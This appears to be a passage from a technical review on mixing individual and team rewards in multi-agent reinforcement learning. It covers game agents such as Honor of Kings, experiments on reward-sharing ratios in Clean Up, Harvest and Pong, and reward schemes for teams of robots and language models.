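The main agent could benefit from playing against an unusual style without adopting it. It played its current self in 60% of training matches and stored versions of itself and the explorers in the rest, with a preference for opponents it found hard to beat. In ablations that started from an agent with a month of training, adding the explorers' best versions to the pool of opponents raised the main agent's Elo rating after another 48 hours. A selfish agent that nobody would choose for a match can therefore be useful in training, because the main agent has to learn to beat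 it. Sun and colleagues found that using the game's built-in opponents for 10% of matches made the agent considerably worse. It came to rely on simple tactics, such as scoring from a pass from the side, that didn't work against better opponents.

The final five-a-side agent seemed to change its tactics depending on the opponent. Against two of eight earlier agents, its players stayed mostly in their own half. Against three, they moved towards midfield, and against the other three, they occupied both ends of the pitch. The maps of player positions combine the whole team, so they don't show whether individual players kept particular roles.

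The system won both the five-a-side and eleven-a-side tracks of the football competition at the 2022 IEEE Conference on Games. Sun and colleagues don't report the scores, so it's unclear how close the matches were. They chose the final agent from the three best candidates partly by its style of play, average number of goals and possession, so the way the winning team played reflects human choice as well as the rewards.

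### Honor of Kings

Honor of Kings is a mobile game in the same genre as Dota 2, the multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA). Two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's home base. Its publisher, Tencent, first trained agents for one-against-one play, so they had no teammates to share a reward with. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) based these agents' rewards on OpenAI Five's and likewise subtracted the opponent's reward.

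For the five-a-side game, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, grouped the rewards into five categories. These are the main entries, with their weights in brackets:

| Category | Rewards |
|---|---|
| Farming | Gold (0.005), experience (0.001), attacking neutral monsters (0.1) |
| Kills, deaths and assists | Killing an enemy hero (1), dying (−1), and others, including assists |
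| Damage | The hero's own health (3), damaging enemy heroes (0.3) |
| Pushing | Attacking turrets (1), attacking the home base (1) |
| Result | Destroying the enemy home base (2.5) |

The critic predicts the reward from each category separately, much like the critic with separate channels in DeepMind's soccer agents. The rewards for gold and dying are almost the same as OpenAI's. Nominally, 500 units of gold earn as much reward as destroying the enemy base.

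Ye and colleagues don't say how these rewards are divided among the five heroes. They don't mention an average over teammates, a number like team spirit, or any reward that belongs to the whole team, so we can't tell whether a hero learned anything from its teammate's gold. The reward for assists does encourage one kind of cooperation without requiring the heroes to share their rewards. A hero can get it for contributing to a kill that a teammate finishes, so it has less reason to steal the final blow.

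Later work with the same game gives a formula. *Hokoff* (2024) is a collection of recorded matches and test tasks that includes a version with three heroes on each side. In that version, hero $i$ receives

$$r_i=\rho_i-\bar e$$

where $\rho_i$ is the weighted sum of the hero's own rewards and $\bar e$ is the average of the same sum for the three opponents. This is OpenAI's formula with team spirit (τ) at 0. A hero gets the full value of its own gain, nothing from a teammate's gain, and a third of a point when one opponent loses a point. It therefore has an interest in weakening the opponents together with its teammates, but it loses immediate reward whenever it leaves gold to one of them.

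The formula still allows for some team reward. If all three heroes receive the reward for damaging a turret or winning, they have common goals before the subtraction. The 2020 system may not have used the same rule, because it played a different version of the game. *Honor of Kings Arena* (2022), a related research environment, lets users define their own rewards, so there may be no single standard.

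Separate rewards may also affect which learning methods work. *Hokoff* compared two versions of an algorithm that learns from recorded matches. In one, each hero learned independently, while in the other, the algorithm decomposed a joint policy for the whole team. The independent version won more often on most datasets. With recordings of the strongest agents, for example, its win rate was 67%, compared with 52% for the joint version. *Hokoff* suggests that credit assignment is harder for the joint version because the heroes have distinct rewards and roles, but didn't test this by giving all heroes the same reward.

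An earlier system, by contrast, combined the two kinds of reward explicitly. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Multi-agent MOBA Game* (2019) used the formula

$$r_t=\rho_1 r_{\text{self}}+\rho_2 r_{\text{global}}$$

where $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are weights. The first part covers changes in the hero's own gold and health, and the second covers towers and the deaths of allies and enemies. The death of an ally thus counts directly in a hero's reward, whereas in OpenAI Five a teammate's death reached a hero only through team spirit. The formula treats gold differently from deaths, so a designer can make heroes protect each other without making them indifferent to who collects the gold.

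### How the Honor of Kings agents played

Ye and colleagues' agents won 40 of 42 matches against professional teams between February and April 2020. In May 2020, they won 97.7% of 642,047 matches against highly ranked public players. They could play 40 heroes, compared with 17 for OpenAI Five. Their response time was 193 milliseconds. They performed about 80 actions a minute, the same as top human players, so they didn't win by acting more often, though they may have timed and aimed their actions better.

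The evidence on teamwork comes from observers. Human teams commonly open the game by spreading across three lanes, with one type of hero in each, but the agents seldom did this. A professional coach called the agents' allocation of resources "a bit weird but effective". After his team copied some of it, he noticed a slight increase in gold and experience in parts of the game. He also learned from the agents that some heroes who usually play in the bottom lane do well in the middle. Ye and colleagues don't report how the agents divided gold within a team or how often one hero gave something up for another.

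Some role specialization began before the match, because a separate program chose the heroes and each hero's abilities suit it to certain tasks. Teams chosen by this program won 86% of simulated matches against randomly chosen teams and 68% against teams of the heroes with the highest individual win rates. A good team therefore needs heroes that work well together, however the agents are rewarded. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) presents hero selection as the system's important advance.

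Ye and colleagues trained the agents in stages because random combinations of 40 heroes made learning extremely slow. They first trained teachers on fixed teams, then trained one network to imitate all the teachers, and then trained that network on random teams. This took 336 hours, while training on random teams from the start still hadn't succeeded after 480 hours. All heroes used the same network, as in OpenAI Five, so some of their coordination may have come from shared parameters. The ablations tested the training stages, the critic and the choice of heroes, but not the reward weights or who received the rewards, so the system's victories are not evidence for or against any particular mix of individual and team reward.

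### Soccer robots and simulations in 2025 and 2026

None of the papers on the humanoids, NetEase's football agents or Tencent's five-a-side agents describes a planned increase in team reward like OpenAI's. But *Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies* (2025) still mixes individual and team reward. Its players in three-a-side simulated soccer get a small individual reward for moving towards the ball. The whole team gets a larger reward when the ball moves towards the opponents' goal, and the largest reward is for scoring.

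Another reward, based on a player's average distance from its teammates, is meant to stop players from crowding together. It resembles the reward for spreading out that DeepMind added to humanoid football, where the version with extra coordination rewards did worse. The 2025 experiments compare learning algorithms, not rewards, so they don't show whether spacing rewards work better in the simpler game.

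Other researchers use only team reward and rely on the learning algorithm for credit assignment. *QLLM* (2025) tests such a method on short scenarios in Google Research Football. All the agents get a reward when one of them carries the ball closer to the goal, and another when the team scores, with a bonus for longer shots. Sharing these rewards removes the rivalry over who scores, but the bonus can still discourage a useful pass, because an easy goal from close range earns the team less than a successful long shot.

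*Speaking the Language of Teamwork* derives individual rewards from a language model's rankings. In its rescue game, an agent could earn reward for turning towards the right target before it had rescued anyone. Because this individual reward is for a contribution to the team, it needn't encourage selfish play the way a reward for personal gold does. However, it depends on how well the language model recognizes contributions.

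Soccer robots also have to learn more basic skills. *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2025) gives a robot 15 points for a goal and takes away 1,000 for a fall. In *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams* (2025), a four-legged robot learning to kick earns reward for getting behind the ball, facing the commanded direction, kicking, and then steadying itself. These rewards train skills that a team can use, but they don't train a player to decide when to pass.

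Even the skills of one player can require conflicting rewards. A kick should speed the ball up, while trapping the ball should slow it down. *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do* (2026) avoids the conflict by switching between rewards instead of blending them:

$$r_t=r_t^{\text{shared}}+\sum_c \mathbf{1}_{\{c_t=c\}}\,r_t^c$$

At each step, the robot receives the reward for its current skill $c_t$ but not the rewards for other skills. "Shared" here means reward terms that apply to every skill, such as good posture, not rewards that teammates share.

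A robot that has learned these skills still needs a way to choose between them during a match. In simulation, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Real-Time Decision-Making in Robotic Soccer for Virtual Environments* (2025) uses one policy to plan where each robot should go over a longer period and another to control its immediate actions. The rewards encourage the robots to pressure the ball, take up good shooting positions and score. With this division, designers can teach kicking and balance through individual reward, but they still have to decide how much of the reward for positioning and scoring to share among teammates.

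## Experiments that vary the share of team reward

Researchers have also directly tested how much reward teammates should share, mostly in small games where they could change the mix while keeping nearly everything else the same. Full sharing did best in some of these games and partial sharing in others, while purely individual reward usually did worst.

The experiments use different formulas, but several of them amount to team spirit (τ) under another name. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, let each of $n$ agents keep a fraction $s$ of its own reward and divide the rest equally among the others:

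$$r_i' = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

With $s = 1-\tau(n-1)/n$, this is OpenAI's formula for a team of $n$, before the subtraction of the opponents' average. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, use the same rule but describe each setting by a ratio that is easier to compare between teams of different sizes. It is the value to an agent of a point that one teammate earns, divided by the value of a point it earns itself:

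$$q = \frac{1-s}{(n-1)\,s} = \frac{\tau}{n-(n-1)\tau}$$

This sharing ratio is 0 under individual reward and 1 under team reward. A team spirit of 0.8 gives a ratio of 0.67 in a team of two, but only 0.44 in a team of five.

### How much more data team reward needs

In Bagnell and Ng's worst case, the data needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents. Each of $n$ agents in this game chooses one of two actions, once. One action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and the agents don't know which is which. If every agent sees its own reward, one trial is enough, because any agent that got 0 can switch. If they see only the average reward, the trial shows how many agents chose correctly but not which ones. They could change one agent's action at a time and see whether the average rises, but this takes about $n$ more trials.

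The proof that no algorithm can escape this growth works by counting. The average can take only $n+1$ values, so $m$ trials can produce at most $(n+1)^m$ different records, and a learning algorithm can end up with at most that many different policies. If the right actions are random, any one policy has a chance of at most $e^{-0.32n}$ of getting 90% of them right. To come within 0.05 of the best possible average, an algorithm may therefore need at least

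$$m \ge \frac{0.32\,n+\ln(1/4)}{\ln(n+1)}$$

trials. For 100,000 traffic lights, an example that Bagnell and Ng use, this is about 2,800 trials, and for 1,000 agents it is 46. For five agents it is less than one, so the theorem places no limit at all on how fast a Dota 2 team could learn from team reward.

With local rewards, the amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of $n$, but this result requires more assumptions. Each agent may directly influence only a limited number of neighbours, the algorithm must be given the list of these neighbours, and exploration must reach every local situation often enough. The algorithm estimates separately how each agent's surroundings change and what reward the agent receives. The chance that one estimate is badly wrong shrinks exponentially with the amount of data, so keeping many estimates accurate at once takes only a little more data.

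This algorithm uses local rewards only as information. After estimating them, it searches for the policy with the highest average reward over all agents, so no agent is selfish. The theorem is an argument for giving a learning algorithm each agent's individual reward, which is different from having each agent maximize its own reward.

Bagnell and Ng compared local and team reward in a simulated ring of computers where a failed machine makes its neighbours more likely to fail. Agents that learned only from rewards in their own neighbourhood needed about the same number of examples whatever the size of the network, even with more than 100 machines. With team reward, the number grew roughly linearly with network size. But Bagnell and Ng warn that agents trained on local reward may never reach the best cooperative solution.

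### Pong between rivals and partners

Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, varied the mix in the video game Pong. Two players, each with its own network, hit a ball back and forth. A player that misses the ball always loses 1 point, and its opponent receives $\rho$ points. The researchers trained a pair of players at each of nine values of $\rho$, from +1, the normal game, to −1, where both players lose a point whoever misses.

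This blends the normal score with a shared penalty. If the penalty has weight $w$, the player that scores receives $(1-w)-w$, so $\rho = 1-2w$.

| Reward for scoring, ρ | Weight of the shared penalty | Paddle hits per point | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7.2 | 114 |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 7.6 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 6.9 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 4.5 | 276 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 0.625 | 5.2 | 449 |
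| −0.5 | 0.75 | 6.2 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 0.875 | 410 | 592 |
| −1 | 1 | 655 | 393 |

As the shared penalty grew, rallies first became shorter, then recovered slightly, and then became about 66 times as long between $\rho=-0.5$ and $\rho=-0.75$. In the longest rallies, the players cooperated by standing at the top edge of the screen and hitting the ball horizontally between them. This is stable because, at the edge, a random move can take a paddle out of position in only one direction. Anyone who had tested only values down to $\rho=-0.5$ would have concluded that sharing the penalty does not lengthen rallies.

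When the reward for scoring was zero or negative, the players also stopped serving. They waited about 400 frames or more, roughly the time it takes for one of the built-in random actions to launch the ball by accident. This fits the reward, since playing could only lower it. Although full sharing made the two players' interests identical, it didn't reward what a spectator would call good Pong.

The spread at $\rho=-0.75$ is larger than the average, so some rallies went on almost indefinitely and others ended quickly. All the figures come from ten games per trained pair, so they don't show how much the results would differ if the agents were trained again. Pong also can't show which mix is best, because changing $\rho$ changes what counts as playing well. Finding the best mix requires games with one fixed measure of success.

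### A game where partial sharing wins

The clearest case is Clean Up, the game from DeepMind's work on evolved rewards. Apples grow only if an agent cleans the river, which earns no reward. The measure of success is the total number of apples, or the average per agent, regardless of how the agents share the reward.

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, used six agents in three teams of two. Each agent's reward was

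$$r_i' = \psi\, r_i + \phi\,\bar r_{\text{team}} + \omega\,\bar r_{\text{all}}$$

where the last two terms contain the average reward of the agent's team and of all six agents. The three weights add up to 1, and the researchers call them the agent's *credo*. They tried all 21 combinations in steps of 0.2, with eight training runs for each. When $\phi=0$, the formula is team spirit with $\tau=\omega$ and the whole population as the team.

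When all six agents shared all of their reward with each other, they earned an average of 230.3 per episode. Agents that kept a weight of 0.2 on their own reward and shared the other 0.8, with a sharing ratio of 0.4, earned 305.5, or 33% more. This was one of the five best combinations. The other four put a weight of at least 0.6 on the average reward of the two-agent team, and agents using them also earned at least 30% more than agents that shared everything with everyone.

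Guo and colleagues found an even larger gap in their version of the game. The total was 970 with full sharing and 1,780 with a ratio of 0.5. Totals at 0.5 varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 340), but a ratio of 0.25 also beat full sharing, with a total of 1,260 and a standard deviation of only 87.

The evidence from Willis and colleagues is weaker. With seven agents and five training runs, the total in Clean Up was again highest at a ratio of 0.5, but the totals at the next two ratios, 0.6 and 0.75, were not significantly lower. In separate runs that started from agents trained alone, a ratio of 0.5 also did better than full team reward.

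In all three studies, the best result came at a ratio of 0.4 or 0.5. I would not read too much into those values, because all three tested widely spaced ratios with the same learning algorithm, and Willis and Du worked on two of the studies.

### Games where it doesn't

Guo and colleagues ran the same comparison in nine games. Three are versions of Harvest, where picking too many apples ruins the supply. In Coins, an agent harms the other by taking coins of the other's colour. In Coop Mining, one agent can mine iron alone, while gold needs several agents but gives each of them a larger reward. In Mushrooms, some mushrooms reward only the agent that eats them and some reward the other agents. In Gift Refinement, a token becomes more valuable when one agent gives it to another. Another game is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do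 better if neither betrays than if both do.

| Game | Individual reward | Ratio 0.25 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 0.75 | Full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Harvest: Partnership | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
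| Mushrooms | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 144 | 233 | 260 | 226 | 227 |

Individual reward had the lowest total in every game. Full sharing had the highest total in five games, but its lead over a ratio of 0.75 is large only in Gift Refinement. Guo and colleagues conclude that Harvest: Open also needs full sharing, because the total of 393 at 0.75 is just under their cut-off for a good result, 95% of the 420 reached with full sharing. This conclusion is weakly supported, since the gap between the two totals is smaller than the standard deviation of 35 in the fully shared runs. Partial sharing had the highest total in the other four games, but its lead is large only in Clean Up.

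No ratio worked well in every game. Full sharing reached only 54% of the best total in Clean Up, and a ratio of 0.5 reached only 59% in Gift Refinement. A ratio of 0.75 was never best, but it reached at least two-thirds of the best total in every game, so it might be a sensible first guess for an unfamiliar game.

Guo and colleagues also tried keeping each agent's full individual reward and subtracting a penalty when the balance between its reward and the others' average differed from a target. The most altruistic target gave the highest total reward in all nine games. In Clean Up that total was about 1,411, compared with 970 from full sharing, so agents can learn to clean for others while every apple they pick still counts fully for themselves. But the method can make agents too altruistic. In Harvest, some agents left apples unpicked so that others could have them, and the group collected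 fewer overall.

### A different equilibrium

Sharing changes which behaviour pays. Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020), in *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how much weight on the shared reward is enough to make the best joint outcome a Nash equilibrium, so that no agent gains by changing its policy alone. Their agents learn from

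$$r_i' = \alpha\, r_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{own}}$$

where every agent receives the same task reward. Suppose that an agent could gain $g$ of its own reward by abandoning the best joint plan, and that this would lower the task reward by $d$. The agent has no reason to abandon the plan if

$$\alpha > \frac{g}{g+d}$$

If an agent could gain 1 point by deviating from the plan and the task reward would fall by 4, any weight on team reward above 0.2 is enough to remove the incentive to deviate. Raising the weight further doesn't make the plan better for the team. There may still be other equilibria, so agents could settle on a worse one.

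Willis and colleagues looked for such a threshold in games too complex to solve on paper. They trained agents with individual reward, adding players one at a time until all of them were selfish in a full-sized group, and then continued to train the same agents while lowering $s$ in steps. Starting from selfish agents makes this a hard test, because the agents must abandon habits that already work for them. These are the totals around the thresholds, with standard deviations over the five runs:

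| Kept share $s$ | Sharing ratio | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.2 | 208 ± 231 | – |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 ± 171 | 3,646 ± 416 |
| 0.29 | 0.4 | 540 ± 45 | 4,173 ± 374 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 510 ± 48 | 4,613 ± 439 |
| 0.22 | 0.6 | 524 ± 30 | 4,289 ± 674 |
| 0.18 | 0.75 | – | 4,313 ± 504 |

In Commons Harvest, the total nearly doubled between ratios of 0.33 and 0.4. The spread also shrank, because at 0.4 all five groups had stopped stripping the trees bare. More sharing brought no further gain. We would expect this if a certain amount of sharing is enough to remove the incentive to over-harvest.

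The threshold in Clean Up is less clear. Willis and colleagues put it at $s=0.25$ because the total at 0.29 was significantly lower by their p-value cut-off of 0.1 (p = 0.06). With the more common cut-off of 0.05, they would have put the threshold at 0.29.

Since the same agents kept learning as $s$ fell, agents at each lower value had also trained for longer. Extra training alone can't explain the change, though. Willis and colleagues also trained new groups at fixed values of $s$, starting from agents that had learned the game alone. Groups at the threshold became cooperative, but groups with purely individual reward did not. Groups with $s$ slightly above the threshold also became cooperative, but more slowly. At that level, both a selfish and a cooperative outcome may be stable, so the agents' initial behavior can determine which one they reach.

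Willis and colleagues lowered $s$ gradually, which resembles OpenAI's schedule for team spirit, but they did so to find the threshold, not to test whether gradual sharing works better than a constant share.

### Easier learning

Incentives can explain why some sharing beats none, but not why partial sharing beats full sharing in Clean Up. Under full sharing, each agent's reward is highest when the group's total is highest. If another mix leads to a higher total, the fully sharing agents have missed an outcome that would have given each of them more reward. They either failed to find it or got stuck in a worse equilibrium, and both are problems of learning.

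Radke, Guo, Willis and their colleagues all suggest that partial sharing has an advantage because full sharing makes credit assignment harder, a concern similar to OpenAI's when it started with a low team spirit. None of the three groups tested this explanation separately. One way to do so would be to keep full sharing but give the learning algorithm a better way to work out who had contributed. If that removed the advantage of partial sharing in Clean Up, the case for this explanation would be much stronger.

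Durugkar and colleagues' experiments are the clearest example of individual reward that helps learning, partly because the reward isn't selfish in the ordinary sense. Their individual reward, $r_{\text{own}}$, encourages an agent to act in a style it prefers, which the researchers infer from recordings of an existing policy. In one task, four predators must surround a prey on a small grid, and they get a reward only at the end. Three of the four preferred styles came from policies that could already catch the prey, so the individual reward in effect gave the predators frequent hints about how to catch it.

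The researchers tested 23 combinations of preferences under many sets of weights, with eight or nine runs each. For a variety of combinations, some mixture of preferences and task reward did better than task reward alone. They then searched for the best weights for a given set of preferences. After 34 trials, the best weights found for the predators' task reward were 0.15, 0.09, 0.19 and 0.35, so all four agents learned mostly from their own preferences. The predators caught the prey in 17.68 steps on average, less than half as many as the strongest baseline needed. In a second task, four agents each play one note and have to produce valid chords. The best weights for this task were 0.98, 0.69, 0.95 and 0.49, and the reward was more than three times as high as with task reward alone.

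The search tried each set of weights only once, so luck probably makes the winners look somewhat better than they are. More strangely, an intermediate weight still beat pure task reward when the preferred style was to act at random, which gives no hint about how to catch prey, although such agents did worse overall. Durugkar and colleagues say their theory doesn't explain the benefit, since under that theory individual preferences can at best do no harm.

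Sharing can also help agents learn in a game without a conflict of interest. Willis and colleagues expected a conflict in a mushroom game with five agents, where a red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it and a green one gives 0.4 to every agent. But eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so an agent that eats green ones benefits later when others eat the new ones. Selfish agents learned this when the researchers added players one at a time. Agents that started in the full group ate almost only red ones, even though each would have gained by switching.

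Reward exchange did not help the agents that had already learned to eat green mushrooms, and their total reward fell slightly. By contrast, Guo and colleagues found that sharing raised the total reward in their mushroom game from 232 to 415. Their agents may have been like the ones that never discovered the green mushrooms. If so, sharing made a delayed benefit easier to notice, and the improvement is weak evidence about selfishness.

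Learning can also produce more cooperation than the incentives justify. Radke and colleagues put 25 agents in five teams and had random pairs play the Prisoner's Dilemma. They did five runs for each of the 21 mixes in nine versions of the game. Each agent knew which team its partner belonged to. An agent that cooperated lost 1, 2 or 3 points, and its partner gained 5. The researchers calculated that betrayal was the better choice in eight of the nine versions for agents that shared reward only with their own team. Yet such agents learned to cooperate in five versions, and in the one that Radke and colleagues plot, nearly all also cooperated with other teams.

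Radke and colleagues think that averaging rewards across a team made them less variable, and that successful cooperation with teammates carried over to strangers. Sharing may also have hidden from agents what they lost by helping strangers. When an agent in a five-agent team gives up 1 point to help a stranger, the team average falls by only 0.2, which is easy to miss among everyone else's results. Overlooking this loss was good for the population but bad for the agent's own team, so the same effect could be a weakness in a contest between teams.

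### Cleaners, pickers and free riders

Radke and colleagues found that under full sharing in Clean Up, too many agents did the unrewarded job of cleaning the river, almost the reverse of the free riding one would expect. In the run they plot for full sharing, four of the six agents cleaned and only two picked apples, more than 700 each. The cleaners received a sixth of every apple anyway, so they had little incentive to pick, and the group stayed in this arrangement although a better one existed.

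When each agent's own reward had a weight of 0.2, two agents cleaned and four picked about 600 apples each. This weight was enough to make two cleaners switch to picking apples, and the remaining two still earned enough from the shared reward to keep cleaning.

These counts come from one run that Radke and colleagues chose as typical, but the counts overstate the usual benefit. Four agents with 600 apples each would average 400 across the group of six, well above the 305.5 the researchers report for this mix. Some of the other runs presumably divided the work less well.

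Agents did free ride when they shared too little. In another set of runs, agents shared reward only within their teams of two. When each agent put a weight of 0.6 on its team's average reward and 0.4 on its own, one team split into a cleaner and a picker. In a second team, the agent that should have cleaned kept leaving for the orchard and relied partly on the first team's cleaner. The third team didn't commit anyone to cleaning. The average reward was 249.8. With the team's weight at 0.8, two teams each had a full-time cleaner, and the average rose to 299.4.

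Willis and colleagues saw a similar change in recordings of their agents. Under individual reward, three agents cleaned the river at the start, left as soon as apples appeared, and came back only when the apples ran out. After training with reward exchange, one of the three cleaned all the time and picked nothing. This is the kind of lasting role that was hard to confirm in Capture the Flag, though recordings of one run can't show how often it develops.

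In Commons Harvest, seven agents with full team reward collected less than one agent had collected alone, because they got in each other's way. Willis and colleagues point out that all seven would have been better off if one had harvested while the other six waited in an empty corner. Those six would be free riders by the usual definition, even though their waiting would help the team.

### Mixed rewards for other teams since 2025

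*Asynchronous Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Limited Communication* (2025) compares four reward structures in a navigation task where agents act at different times and have to reach their goals without colliding. Agents had the highest success rate and the fewest collisions when each received its goal reward only once and the active agents shared rewards. Giving the goal reward only once also reduced collisions by itself, so how often a reward is given can matter as well as who receives it.

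For teams of language models, *COSAC* includes an experiment in which several agents answer multiple-choice reasoning questions. All of them receive the same reward,

$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{ind}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{cons}}$$

where $r_{\text{ind}}$ is the share of agents with the right answer. The other term, $r_{\text{cons}}$, is the share that agree on the most common answer if that answer is right, and zero if it is wrong. If two of five agents are right but the other three agree on the same wrong answer, $r_{\text{ind}}$ is 0.4 and $r_{\text{cons}}$ is 0.

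The experiment used ten questions and values of 0, 0.5 and 1 for $\alpha$. *COSAC*'s method for working out each agent's contribution outperformed the alternatives at every value, by the largest margin when only consensus counted. That fits the credit-assignment explanation, because when only consensus counts, a right answer earns nothing unless enough other agents also give it. However, even at $\alpha=1$, an agent with a wrong answer receives the same reward as one with the right answer, so this is not a mix of individual and team reward, despite the name of the first term.

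Other designers assign no individual credit. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains every agent in a language-model team on a single team reward and leaves the agents to learn their own roles. The paper cites earlier work in the video game StarCraft, where agents with shared parameters did as well with plain team reward as with methods that estimate each agent's contribution. If that holds more widely, the noise in team reward may be a smaller problem than the results in Clean Up suggest, at least for agents that share parameters.

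*s$^3$* (2026) also uses only team reward. The team succeeds if at least one agent reaches the right answer, and the reward is then 1 minus a penalty of up to 0.25 for the text the agents generated. A team that succeeds using half the text it is allowed gets 0.875. The paper argues that averaging the agents' individual results would lead each agent to try to solve the whole problem itself and then argue for a consensus, instead of dividing the work. *COSAC* used that average at $\alpha=1$, but its curves compare learning methods under each reward, not the rewards with each other. Testing the *s$^3$* argument would require training the same agents under both rewards and counting how often each team finds the right answer.
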